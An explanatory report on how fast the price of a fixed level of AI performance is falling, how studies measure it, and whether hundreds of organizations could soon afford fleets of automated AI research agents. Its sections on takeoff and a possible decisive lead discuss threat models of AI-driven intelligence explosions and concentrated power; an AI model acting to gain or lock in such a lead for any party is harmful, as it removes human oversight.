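# Falling inference cost at a fixed level of AI capability, and how many organizations could run automated research

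## Running costs and who could automate AI research

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, a piece of code or a plan for an experiment. It costs money because specialised chips have to do the arithmetic, but the cost of output of a given quality has fallen several-fold a year. Over the same period, AI developers have begun to use their own models to do AI research. Only a few companies could now pay for thousands of AI systems to do research around the clock. If running costs keep falling, hundreds of companies, universities and government bodies may eventually be able to do the same, and how soon they follow the first developer matters a great deal.

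### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which determine how it responds to text. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and gradually adjusts the parameters, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training happens once for a given model, while inference happens with every request.

Much of the writing on how AI abilities spread focuses on the cost of training. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that, if trends at the time continued, the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But an organization that wants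 to use a model somebody else has already trained for research can avoid the cost of training and pay for inference instead.

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about four characters or three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to models charge per million tokens. In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed its model Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Output costs more because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens. This is text the model has already processed in an earlier request, so the provider can reuse that work.

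A task's token cost is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind, added together. Anthropic gives the example of an hour of coding in which Claude Opus 5 takes in 50,000 tokens and puts out 15,000. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.25 and the output costs $0.375. Anthropic adds $0.08 for an hour of running time on the hosting service, which brings the total to $0.705. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input costs $0.07 and the total falls to $0.525.

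An hour with such light token use is probably not typical. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models repairing faults in real software, and the token counts often ran into the millions per task. The counts are high because an agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps using tools, reads the whole record of the job so far in each round. It then writes a response and calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a test, and the result is added to the record before the next round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the agent has re-read 2.45 million tokens after fifty rounds and 9.9 million after a hundred, so doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the re-reading. Bai and colleagues found that these repairs used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. The most expensive of four attempts at the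 same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, the widest gaps in token use reached thirtyfold, and the extra spending did not reliably lead to success.

The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a task. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on five repair tasks, for a total of 2,700 runs. On a single price list, the average run cost about $0.12 at the lowest of three settings for how much the model reasons before acting, and $0.56 at the highest. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found instead that re-reading cached input was the largest cost. Smékal notes that the split depends on the price list and on how much of the input comes from the cache. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens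 that tools returned raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

### Who holds the model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable chips, owned or rented. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and either sells access to the model or uses it only in-house.

Kimi K3 is open-weight, and Smékal, a researcher at Stanford, could run it through an ordinary cloud provider. Tech Brew's *Maybe you don't need the brand name AI* described it in July 2026 as the largest open-weight model yet released, and reported that some analysts compared it to Claude Opus 4.8 at about 40% lower cost. Anthropic now sells two later versions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Developers cannot take back parameters once they release them, so Heim and Pilz treat such a release as irreversibly spreading the model's capabilities.

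Access to a closed model depends on its developer. Anthropic limits how many requests a customer can send based on the customer's tier, and anyone who needs more than the highest standard tier allows has to negotiate with its sales staff. A customer who wants to run tens of thousands of agents at once would presumably have to do this. If a developer decides not to sell access to a model, customers can't buy it at any price.

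### Benchmarks and research agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real reported bugs in open-source software that a model must fix. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that the best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench tasks in late 2023, and that a recent one, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 93.9%. Scores near the top are hard to interpret because benchmarks contain errors. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in one well-known image test are wrong or ambiguous. He relies mainly on the trend across many tests and gives little weight to any single one.

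The fixed-score price is the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches a given benchmark score. The annual price factor is the number by which that price is divided in a year, so a factor of 10 means the same score costs a tenth as much a year later. Scores also depend on how much one spends to get them. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) observes that recent models perform better when they have more computation to reason with, and that abilities that are expensive to elicit today soon become cheap for many users.

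A research agent is a model that plans a study, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results over many steps with little supervision. Existing systems do parts of this well. On CORE-Bench, which requires an agent to rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But on PostTrainBench, which has agents improve a small open-weight model by further training, Clark reports that the top systems scored 25–28% as of April 2026, compared with 51% for human experts.

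Clark concludes that AI can already automate very large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research in the fuller sense, because he sees no sign yet that AI systems produce radically new ideas. But he argues that the field rarely needs them, because people mostly scale up something that works, see what breaks and repair it. On that basis he gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help. Clark helped found a company that stands to gain if he is right, but he also says it would count against his forecast if AI research turned out to need more originality than AI systems have.

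### Takeoff, and one leader or many

Takeoff is the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress well beyond its earlier pace. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes a version that needs no new chips. It starts from AI that can do everything a remote employee of an AI developer could do. Forethought argues that soon after such a system exists, its developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would look for better designs, training methods and data, and each improvement would make them more capable or reduce the computing power they need.

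Better AI adds research effort, but each new discovery takes more effort than the last, so this feedback could either accelerate or fade. Forethought judges that it is probably strong enough to accelerate, based on past rates of software progress and growth in the number of human researchers. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. Forethought expects both constraints to slow progress without necessarily stopping it, because experiments and training runs have become more efficient over time.

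People also disagree about how takeoff would affect the balance of power. A single developer might gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that nobody else can contest it, or many developers and states might stay in contention throughout. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for something close to the second outcome. It argues that powerful AI will be easy to reproduce once somebody has built it, because chips get cheaper, parameters leak or developers release them, staff change employers, and followers can train on the outputs of the leader's model. The essay also considers the opposing view that the first sufficiently capable system would let its owner shut rival projects down. It objects that people who hold this view usually leave the mechanism vague, and that even if one exists, others would be catching up while it took effect.

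### The argument in four premises

The case that cheap inference favours many contenders needs a standard for taking part. Take a fleet of 30,000 research agents running without pause, and call it the reference fleet. A capable organization is one with the model, the chips or cloud access, the money and the staff to run that fleet. The diffusion delay is the time between the first developer running it and some given number of other organizations being able to. The argument then goes:

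1. The price of a fixed benchmark score falls fast.
2. The ability to do research gets cheaper as benchmark scores do.
3. A low enough price makes hundreds of organizations capable, because they can also get the model and the chips.
4. This happens before the leader's takeoff has run its course.

Each premise can fail while the other three hold.

The evidence that prices have fallen is strong, but it covers only past prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The steepest falls came in the latest year of its data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last. Much of the evidence also concerns the price per token, and agents that read and write more tokens can offset part of the saving. Tech Brew notes that the most capable models use a lot more tokens.

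A lower price for a given benchmark score may not make automated research cheap. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a stronger model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* raises the possibility that part of the measured price decline arises because benchmarks overstate the ability of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle in other work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as good general agents, however well they are distilled. If Clark's doubt about originality is right, falling prices could give hundreds of organizations cheap automated engineering but not cheap automated science.

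An organization that can afford to run automated research may still lack access to the models or chips it needs. The leading developer may never release or sell a model good enough to do research, and governments can restrict chips. CNAS estimated that by 2027 developers confined to the older chips that American export rules allowed might pay about ten times as much for training, if the controls worked perfectly. Older chips would presumably raise running costs too. Clark expects that if demand for AI keeps outrunning the supply of computing, somebody will have to decide who gets it. Some buyers might then be unable to get a model even at its published price.

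Timing depends on how the diffusion delay compares with the length of the takeoff, and nobody has observed either. The two are probably related. Automated researchers would presumably work partly on making inference cheaper, and their discoveries might reach other organizations quickly or stay inside the company that made them.

If all four premises hold, many organizations could afford automated research at some fixed standard, but they would not necessarily match the leader. Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability because it costs less, and the performance effect lets an actor reach a higher capability for the same money. In their illustration, a large investor reaches some dangerous capability first, and by the time a smaller company matches it, the large investor has reached a more dangerous one. Their model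 assumes that everyone benefits equally from improvements and that nobody's spending changes. The gap would widen if the leader kept its methods secret or increased its budget faster than others, and it would narrow if the leader released its parameters or if the capability had a ceiling. Heim and Pilz advise governments both to keep close oversight of the largest developers, who will meet new dangers first, and to prepare for the same capabilities to reach many other actors soon afterwards.

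## Measuring the price of a fixed level of performance

Companies publish prices per token, not per level of performance, so researchers have to match each model's price with its scores. They also have to choose a way to hold performance constant as the models on sale change. Some track the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. Others fit an equation that relates the cost of running a whole benchmark to the score and the date. A third method is the quality-adjusted price index, which economists have long applied to computers and which uses the prices of models across the whole market. Published estimates of the factor by which prices fall each year range from under 2 to 900. A hundredfold fall takes more than six years at a factor of 2 and less than two years at a factor of 13, so forecasts of when research agents will become affordable depend largely on which estimate is used.

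### The cheapest model above a threshold

The threshold method starts from a score that some well-known model reached. GPT-4, for instance, got 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. The researcher goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that scores at least 33% and costs less than every earlier model that did so. Epoch AI did this in March 2025 for six benchmarks and a range of scores. Its price was the price per million tokens, with three parts input to one part output. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, six models made the list:

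| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices against time. The line falls from $53.03 at the first date to $0.08 at the last, about 660-fold in 21 months, or about 40-fold a year. The prices themselves fell about 310-fold, or 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because most of the fall came in early 2024, when the price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 in under three months. After that the price hardly changed, although the models available for 12 or 13 cents got much better.

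Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold across all its benchmarks and scores, with a median of 50-fold. The median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI left out models from before 2024. The steepest decline is in the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. That estimate rests on four models, the fewest Epoch AI would accept, all released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, about 60-fold, and the fitted line falls about 53-fold. Extending the line's pace to twelve months gives roughly 900-fold, though no score in the data actually became that much cheaper in a year.

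The estimates also share models. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, is the last and cheapest entry in nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, across four benchmarks. If its scores overstate its ability, all nine estimates of the price decline are too steep. DeepSeek-V3, which came out thirteen days later and also beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, cost $0.48, four times as much as Phi 4. The scores are also noisy. Where two groups had tested the same model on GPQA Diamond, their scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. When many models are near a threshold, the cheapest one to clear it will sometimes have done so by chance.

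Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because their token counts make the price per token misleading. For six of its trends, it also calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, which had fallen about as fast as the token price. Where the two differed most, the cost fell by a factor of 200 and the token price by a factor of 400.

### From tokens to tasks

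Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The Plunging Price of Thought*, in which Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured dollars per question instead of dollars per token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different points over the last three years, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess. The search covered models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so a strong model on a low setting can be the cheapest option (Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). The measure therefore includes reasoning models and counts all the tokens they use.

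The cost of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, it fell 39–43% a quarter on games benchmarks and 50–52% on mathematics benchmarks, or by factors of about 7 to 9 and 16 to 19 a year.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls much faster when the score is new. Emberson and Roodman found that it drops about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches the score as the best in the field, and 32% a quarter after two years. These rates equal about 75-fold and 5-fold declines a year. The pattern is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman suggest that sellers can charge a scarcity premium for a new capability until competition and engineering remove it. If so, part of the early fall is in price and not in the cost of producing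 the output, a distinction that matters to anyone who plans to run a model on their own chips.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the report's most striking example. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cost about $0.30 a question to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 in mid-2026. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year. Either the date or the model is wrong, since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and only the smaller o3-mini in January. The example is also a poor guide to the average rate of decline, because it starts at about the time the score was new, when prices fall fastest.

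Roodman and Bye present the 13-fold rate as the pace of the past five years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Emberson and Roodman tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier part of their chart. The chart uses a single score, 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. The claim that AI has become cheaper faster than DNA sequencing or lithium batteries compares three years of measurements, plus an extrapolation, with decades of data on the older technologies. That claim may well be right, but the 13-fold rate for 2023 to 2026 is better supported.

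A smaller case shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Epoch AI looked at what it took to get about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million, at roughly three times the price per token. So although the price per token rose, the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is about fivefold a year. From this and other cases, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance generally falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

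### A regression on score and date

The threshold method needs a separate series for each score and can use only the few models that set a new low. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, put all the scores on a benchmark into one equation. They collected prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares models, for April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they took the lowest price that any provider charged and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it on the benchmark. This gave the dollar cost of running the whole benchmark once. They then estimated:

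log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

Here t is the date in years and ε is whatever the score and date do not explain. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1.1 for 75% and about 2.2 for 90%. On this scale, the step from 75% to 90% equals the step from 50% to 75%, which suits benchmarks because their last questions are usually the hardest. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given date.

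The time coefficient β₂ measures how cost changes each year at a fixed score. If two models have the same score but came out a year apart, their β₀ and β₁ terms cancel, and the expected difference in log cost is β₂. With natural logarithms, the later model costs e^β₂ times as much as the earlier one, and the annual price factor is e^(−β₂). If β₂ is −1.67, the cost of the same score falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

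For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues used only models on the Pareto frontier. They dropped any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower cost, because a sensible buyer would not choose it. On GPQA Diamond, with 53 observations, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On AIME, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics contest, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. With every model included, the factors were 3.8 and 7.0. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the equation treats errors as independent even though a model whose price changed several times appears several times.

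SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of the software repairs in SWE-bench, is the closest of the three benchmarks to what a research agent does, but Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 observations for it. The factor was 4.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means that prices rose, so the data are consistent with no fall in the price of repairing software to a fixed standard.

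A single β₂ also wrongly assumes that all scores get cheaper at the same rate. When Gundlach and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond scores into bands and fitted the equation within each, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the figure of 5.3 averages over very different rates. Averaging may also obscure a pattern that is clear in Epoch AI's table, that the price of a score has little room to fall once the smallest models on sale can reach it, because even a very small model costs something to run.

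### A quality-adjusted price index

Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product from month to month, which works badly when quality improves through new products. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens all year and a much better one is released in June, also at $10. An index that tracks each product's own price stays flat, although buyers now get much more for the same money. A hedonic index adjusts for quality by estimating how price depends on it, then calculating how the price of a given quality changes over time.

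Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built such an index for text and code models. Quality had to come first. No benchmark has scored every model, so Zhu estimated one capability number per model from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a statistical model from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and a model's capability is the number that best accounts for all its scores. Ten older benchmarks serve as anchors that tie the early models and the recent ones to one scale. Zhu then joined the capability numbers to posted list prices and estimated:

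log(price of model e in month t) = α + β · (capability of e) + δₜ + ε

The monthly δₜ terms track how the price of a given level of capability changes. The premium that buyers pay for extra capability shrank over the period, so Zhu estimated the equation over rolling 13-month windows and joined the results.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in log price per token (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.1 to 2.4). An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 0.07 a year in log terms. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Zhu also tried two other ways of handling the error in the capability numbers, and repeated all three analyses without some suspect anchor benchmarks. Across the six versions, the annual fall in log price ranged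 from 0.34 to 0.89, or a factor of 1.4 to 2.4.

The decline came in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. Cheap, capable models arrived in both months, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. From January to July 2026 the index rose by a net 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. That interval is consistent with a modest fall, but not with one at the 2025 rate.

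The endpoints of the window matter for the same reason. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the rate to 0.43, because it drops the February step. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the headline figure in an earlier version of Zhu's paper. Zhu withdrew that figure after finding that August was the only month whose prices came from live websites instead of archived pages. Nearly all of July's listings were missing in August, and nearly all of August's were new. The 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall in August came mostly from the change of source.

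Zhu then tried to build the index per completed task, but the data did not show whether it was rising or falling. Of his three versions, one rose by 0.31 a year, one rose by 0.79 and one fell by 0.48, and all their intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. His series also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest routes. His results neither confirm nor contradict their 13-fold rate.

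### Why the rates differ

| Source | Price of | Models that count | Period | Annual price factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | A token | Cheapest at or above each score, no reasoning models | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Emberson and Roodman | A question | Cheapest route to each score | 2023 to 2026 | About 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark | Those on the Pareto frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 (GPQA Diamond), 11.7 (AIME), 4.7 (SWE-bench Verified) |
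| Zhu, main index | A token | All with a price and a capability estimate | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest listings | A token | Cheapest above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 or 2.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below those Epoch AI published in 2025. They counted all the tokens a model uses, they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and they left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because the technology was new. The last reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the fastest falls began after January 2024. A better explanation may be that Gundlach and colleagues pooled high and low scores. In their top band on GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year, which is not very far from Epoch AI's median of 50, but slower falls in the lower bands pull the average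 down. Epoch AI's practice of extrapolating a few months' fall to a whole year probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

Measuring cost per task instead of per token can raise or lower the estimate. A cheap reasoning model can use so many tokens that a task costs more than one would expect from the token price. Gundlach and colleagues had this case in mind. On FrontierMath, the newer model cost more per token but less per task.

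The widest gap, between Zhu's 1.7 and the other estimates, comes mostly from a difference in what they measure. A threshold series tracks the price for a buyer who has a fixed need and switches to the cheapest adequate model the day it appears. Zhu's index tracks all list prices without weighting them by usage, so a premium model that few people buy counts as much as a popular cheap one. That is roughly what a statistical agency needs, since it has to describe the whole market. An organization deciding whether it can afford research agents is much closer to the buyer in the threshold series, because it can choose its model and ignore the rest.

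The choice between the cheapest models and the whole market does not explain all of the gap, however. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability, which is the closest his data comes to a threshold series. That price fell by 0.46 a year in logs for the median capability of January 2025 and by 0.84 for the 75th percentile, or factors of only 1.6 and 2.3. The estimate for the 75th percentile is very uncertain, with values from 1.2 to 4.3 depending on how one resolves the error in the capability numbers. The period must explain part of the remaining gap, since Zhu's window includes the flat months of 2026 and misses the steep fall of 2024. The unit must also explain part of it, because a price per token does not reflect the savings from a model that needs fewer tokens. The rest may come from how he measures quality. A model can reach a threshold on one benchmark by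 being good at that kind of question, but it has to do well on many benchmarks at once to reach a high capability on Zhu's scale.

One check in Zhu's paper found a faster decline. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell by a factor of 7 a year (1.94 in logs), or about 21 (3.07 in logs) when he weighted each model by the tokens people used. Both rates are in the range of the threshold studies. The subset is small and covers one year, but it suggests that the models people buy became cheaper for their quality much faster than the average listing did.

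Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, Zhu, and Gundlach and colleagues all use prices from Artificial Analysis and scores from Epoch AI. Their agreement that prices are falling is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies, and an error in the shared scores would affect all three.

### Contaminated benchmarks

The most obvious possible cause of such an error is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data and raise its score above its real ability. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, which Emberson and Roodman call "benchmark-maxxing". Either way, the price of a fixed score can fall even though the price of useful work has not.

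Threshold methods are especially vulnerable to inflated benchmark scores because they keep only the cheapest model that reaches the threshold. If one model in fifty has inflated scores and a low price, that model sets the measured price. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that overfitting could raise scores, and said that developers seemed to have used knowledge of benchmarks in training more often since 2024. The fastest price declines it measured also came after January 2024. The timing does not show that one caused the other, but part of the measured acceleration could come from increased training aimed at benchmarks.

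Zhu made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of contamination. He tried to compare how models released before and after a benchmark's publication scored on it, relative to their ability elsewhere. He could not do this for seven of his ten anchor benchmarks because nearly every model came out after the benchmark was published. He then compared models by year of release. On six of the nine anchors he could test this way, models of equal overall capability scored differently depending on their release year. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

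Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the measured decline in price shrank. Under his main method, the log rate of decline fell from 0.51 to 0.34, a change that could be due to chance. Under the two others, it fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38, and both changes were statistically distinguishable from zero. The decline shrank because a price index depends on the distances between models, which the new scale changed. A more capable model has a smaller price premium on the new scale, so the same improvement in quality lowers the index by less.

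This result is relevant to the other studies, though it does not carry over directly. Epoch AI's and Gundlach and colleagues' estimates both use GPQA Diamond scores without such an audit. Emberson and Roodman argue that benchmark-maxxing cannot explain their whole result, and a 725-fold price difference is indeed a lot to attribute to it. But contamination could easily make a true factor of 5 appear as 10, and none of these studies can rule that out.

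### The range for a research agent

The evidence supports an estimate that the lowest price per task of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 per year. The low end comes from Gundlach and colleagues' result on GPQA Diamond and Epoch AI's FrontierMath case, and the high end from Emberson and Roodman's average over five benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 11.7 on AIME also falls within this range. Factors in the hundreds cover only a few months after a capability first appeared, so they shouldn't be used in a forecast of several years.

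The price of reaching a new score on a hard benchmark may well fall faster than this at first, perhaps thirtyfold or more in the first year, and then more slowly. The slowdown that Emberson and Roodman found implies that compounding the first year's factor would overstate the fall over several years. Prices may also fall at a different rate at the start of automated research than in later years, because the first models capable of research would be new products with a scarcity premium.

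Prices may be falling more slowly than these estimates suggest. The estimates come almost entirely from exam questions, mathematics and games, and for software repair the data are consistent with no fall. Contamination probably biases the measured rates upward. Zhu's index was flat through the first half of 2026. It measures list prices per token across the market, not the lowest price of completing a task, but it is the only series here with separate figures for those months. A factor of about 2 a year is a reasonable slow case, close to what Zhu found for the cheapest models above a fixed capability.

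All these factors apply to a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period. Bills have therefore fallen sharply only for organizations content with last year's performance, and have risen for those that always use the newest model.

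## Distillation and other ways to get the same ability from a smaller model

The price of a fixed score falls partly because newer models need less arithmetic to reach it. For each token it reads or writes, a model does roughly two operations per parameter that it uses. Leaving aside cached text, which needs much less work, the arithmetic behind a task is about

operations per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

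where the active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token. Developers have cut the number of active parameters with two methods, mixture of experts and distillation, and they have cut the number of tokens by training models to reason more briefly.

### Using part of the model at a time

Most layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many separate blocks of parameters, the experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores do any work:

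output = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k highest-scoring experts

Here x is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. The router and the experts are trained together, so different experts end up handling different kinds of input.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. It does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but can hold much more of what it learned in training. An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better, but would need about eighteen times as much arithmetic per token.

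The saving does not extend to memory. The router might pick any expert for the next token, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, so holding it requires several of the largest current chips. A university department with a handful of users would leave those chips idle most of the time. The memory requirement matters much less for the reference fleet of 30,000 agents, which would keep the chips busy.

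Developers keep trying to get more ability from a given number of parameters. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. That would make it roughly three to four times smaller than those models, but the claim comes from the company itself, which had just put the model on sale.

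### Reasoning in fewer tokens

Every token that a reasoning model writes before its answer costs money. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To get shorter reasoning, a developer can subtract a small penalty for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − α × tokens written

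Suppose α, the penalty per token, is 0.00001. A correct answer that took 20,000 tokens earns 0.8, a correct answer that took 5,000 earns 0.95, and a wrong guess after 1,000 earns −0.01. The model learns to be brief, but correctness still affects its reward far more than length does. If the developer raises α to 0.0001, the 20,000-token correct answer earns −1 and the quick wrong guess earns −0.1, so the model learns to give up on the hard problems that long reasoning had let it solve.

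In the FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed only about an eighth as many output tokens as o4-mini, which gives some idea of the possible savings. But GPT-5.2 was also a better model in general, so training for brevity can't explain all of the reduction.

The effect can be larger for agents, because an agent that finishes in half as many rounds does only about a quarter of the re-reading. But the saving has to come from doing the job in fewer steps, since cutting text from the agent's record can backfire.

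### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. In the original form, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible output.

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands. It gives every candidate i a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

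pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in the standard version. Ordinary training gives a model only the token that actually came next. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information, for example that one wrong candidate was nearly right and another was absurd.

A well-trained teacher often puts almost all the probability on one candidate, which leaves the student little to learn about the others. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) addresses this by raising the temperature for both models during training. If three candidates have scores of 8, 5 and 2, their probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 3. The ranking stays the same, but the second and third candidates have much more influence on the student.

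The student's training minimizes a loss with a soft part, which compares it with the teacher, and a hard part, which compares it with the correct answer:

L = T² · H(p_teacher, p_student) + λ · H(y, p_student at T = 1)

H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. Both sets of probabilities in the soft part use the raised temperature. In the hard part, y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other, and λ sets how much the correct answer counts. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), on small models that detect pedestrians, uses the same sum without the T² factor. The gradient of the soft part, which is used to adjust the student's parameters, is the difference between the two models' probabilities divided by T. At high temperatures that difference shrinks roughly as 1/T, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². Without the T² factor to correct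 for this, changing the temperature would also unintentionally change the balance between the teacher and the correct answer.

Training the student on the correct labels as well as the teacher's outputs can help even when the teacher is good. The student is usually too small to match the teacher exactly, and the 2015 experiments showed that it helps if the student's errors lean towards the right answer.

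### Learning from written reasoning

To copy probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's score for every candidate token. The teacher's developer has these scores, and so does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher. A customer of a closed model mostly sees finished text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that training on text alone is not strictly distillation, though most people now call it that.

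The developer starts by collecting tasks, such as mathematics problems or software faults. The teacher attempts each one and writes out its reasoning as well as its answer. If a program can check the answers, the developer throws the failures away. The student then trains on the remaining transcripts just as it would on any other text, with the loss

L = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | task, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token that the teacher wrote. This is the hard part of the older loss, with the teacher's text standing in for the correct answer.

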